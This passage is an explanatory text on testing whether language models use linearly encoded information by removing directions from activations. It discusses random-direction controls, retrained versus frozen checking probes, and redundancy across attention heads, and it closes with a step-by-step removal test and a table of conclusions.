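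The number of directions removed also affects the control. On the bracket task, Jiang removed 100 of the transformer's 128 directions, but removing 100 random ones also caused a loss of 0.59. With 32 directions, the loss was 0.83 for the real removal and 0.04 for the random one, which is much better evidence.

Jiang found only one trained model in which complete removal made no difference. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the model still solved the task. This is good evidence that the model didn't need the linearly readable information at that layer. In most runs on pretrained models, new probes still beat chance when Jiang reached the limit of 256 directions, so complete removal might have reduced performance even more.

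Redundancy between attention heads is likely to be a problem when testing whether a model uses information about an entity. If two heads both carry Edda Marlow's occupation, removing it from one may leave the model's answer unchanged because the other still supplies it.

#### Should the researcher fit a new probe?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, object to judging an intervention by what a retrained probe can recover, because the rest of the model stays frozen and can't learn a new way to read the edited vectors. They check interventions with probes trained on unedited vectors, from different examples than those used to design the intervention. A good intervention should change these probes' predictions for the target property and leave their predictions for other properties alone. By this standard, methods that remove a property from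 BERT were less reliable than methods that change its value, such as from singular to plural. For occupations, this would favour changing the encoded occupation from physicist to painter over removing it.

Canby and colleagues are right that a new probe may find information the frozen model can't use. But a checking probe trained before the removal can miss information that the model does use. In Jiang's example, a probe that reads only the first number would suggest that the removal had worked, even if the model reads the second. So an unchanged output is evidence that the model didn't need the information only if a new probe also fails to find it.

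### What a removal test must include

For the invented head output of 128 numbers, a removal test would need these steps:

1. Confirm that a probe can predict the occupations of new people from the head output.
2. Find the directions to remove using only the training people. With eight equally frequent occupations, mean projection removes at most seven independent directions.
3. Remove them while the model runs, and fit new probes to the edited output, the layer's other heads and later layers.
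4. Ask the model for people's occupations, and compare its answers with those after removing seven random directions. The random directions should carry a similar amount of variation.
5. Check that probes for other attributes still work and that answers to unrelated questions, such as birthplace, stay the same.

The result depends on both the new probes and the answers:

| New probes after removal | Answers about occupation | Conclusion |
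|---|---|---|
| Still succeed | Unchanged | The model may or may not use the occupation |
| Still succeed | Much worse than after random removal | The model relies on these directions, but the occupation is still available elsewhere |
| Fall to chance | Unchanged | The model doesn't need linearly readable information about the occupation from this point on |
| Fall to chance | Much worse than after random removal | The model needs the occupation, or something removed with it |

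If the new probes fail on the edited head but succeed on others, the researcher has to repeat the removal on all the heads that carry the occupation and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions from each. Otherwise, unchanged answers show only that the model can answer without this one head's copy of the occupation.
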